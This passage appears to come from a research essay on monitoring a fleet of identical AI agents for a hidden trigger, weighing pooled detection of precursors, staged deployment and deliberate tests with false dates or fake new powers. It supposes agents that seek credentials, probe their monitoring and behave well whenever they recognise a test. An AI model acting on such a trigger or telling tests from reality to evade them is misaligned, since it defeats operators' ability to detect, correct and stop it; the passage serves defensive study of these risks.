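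Once the trigger occurs, detection is easy. The fleet in the running example completes about 69 sessions a minute. If the agents misbehave in every session and the monitor catches half, it produces about 35 flags a minute instead of one every 14 minutes. The outcome then depends on how quickly the operator can review the flags and stop the fleet, and on how much damage the agents can do before then.

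### Precursors, staged deployment and deliberate tests

Real agents may not match the null as exactly as this argument assumes. An agent might look for credentials or ask about its monitoring before the trigger occurs, and its written reasoning or internal activations might differ from a benign agent's even when its actions do not. Any such difference, or *precursor*, makes detection possible again. If every copy is equally likely to show it, the evidence is weak in each copy but spread across the fleet, so a pooled statistic is the right one and a larger fleet makes detection easier.

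Whether this gives a useful warning depends on the monitor. A precursor that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions would take 11 years to detect with the running example's monitor, but three days with a monitor that raised no false flags. A general suspicion score would probably be too slow, so the operator has to know what kind of precursor to look for.

*Staged deployment*, in which the operator first releases an agent to a small part of the fleet, does more to limit damage than to provide evidence. Suppose the operator starts with 100 instances for 30 days, and the trigger has a 1% chance of occurring each day. The trigger has a 26% chance of occurring during this stage, and if it does, 100 instances misbehave instead of 10,000. If it doesn't, the operator has 30 clean days, which are consistent with a daily probability of up to 9.5%. A small first stage also can't reveal a trigger that occurs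 only when the whole fleet is running.

Deliberate tests are more promising because the operator doesn't have to wait for the trigger. The operator can give an isolated copy a false date, a simulated change of tools or a message that appears to grant new powers. Because all the copies share the same weights, one copy's response is evidence about the rest, and 10,000 copies could try 10,000 different triggers at the same time. The number of distinct triggers matters much more than the number of times the operator repeats each one.

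The chance that the tests find the problem is roughly the probability that they include the real trigger, multiplied by the probability that the agent responds to the imitation as it would to the real trigger. If these probabilities are 50% and 60%, the tests find the problem 30% of the time. The second probability may be hard to raise, because whether a model believes a situation is real may affect what it does, as in the Mythos 5 incident. If an agent recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the tests again have power equal to their size.

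Deliberate tests therefore provide a guarantee only for triggers that the operator has thought of and imitated convincingly. For other triggers, the operator can reduce how many copies respond at once. Running part of the fleet on a different model would limit the damage from a trigger that affects only one set of weights, though two models trained on similar data might share a trigger.
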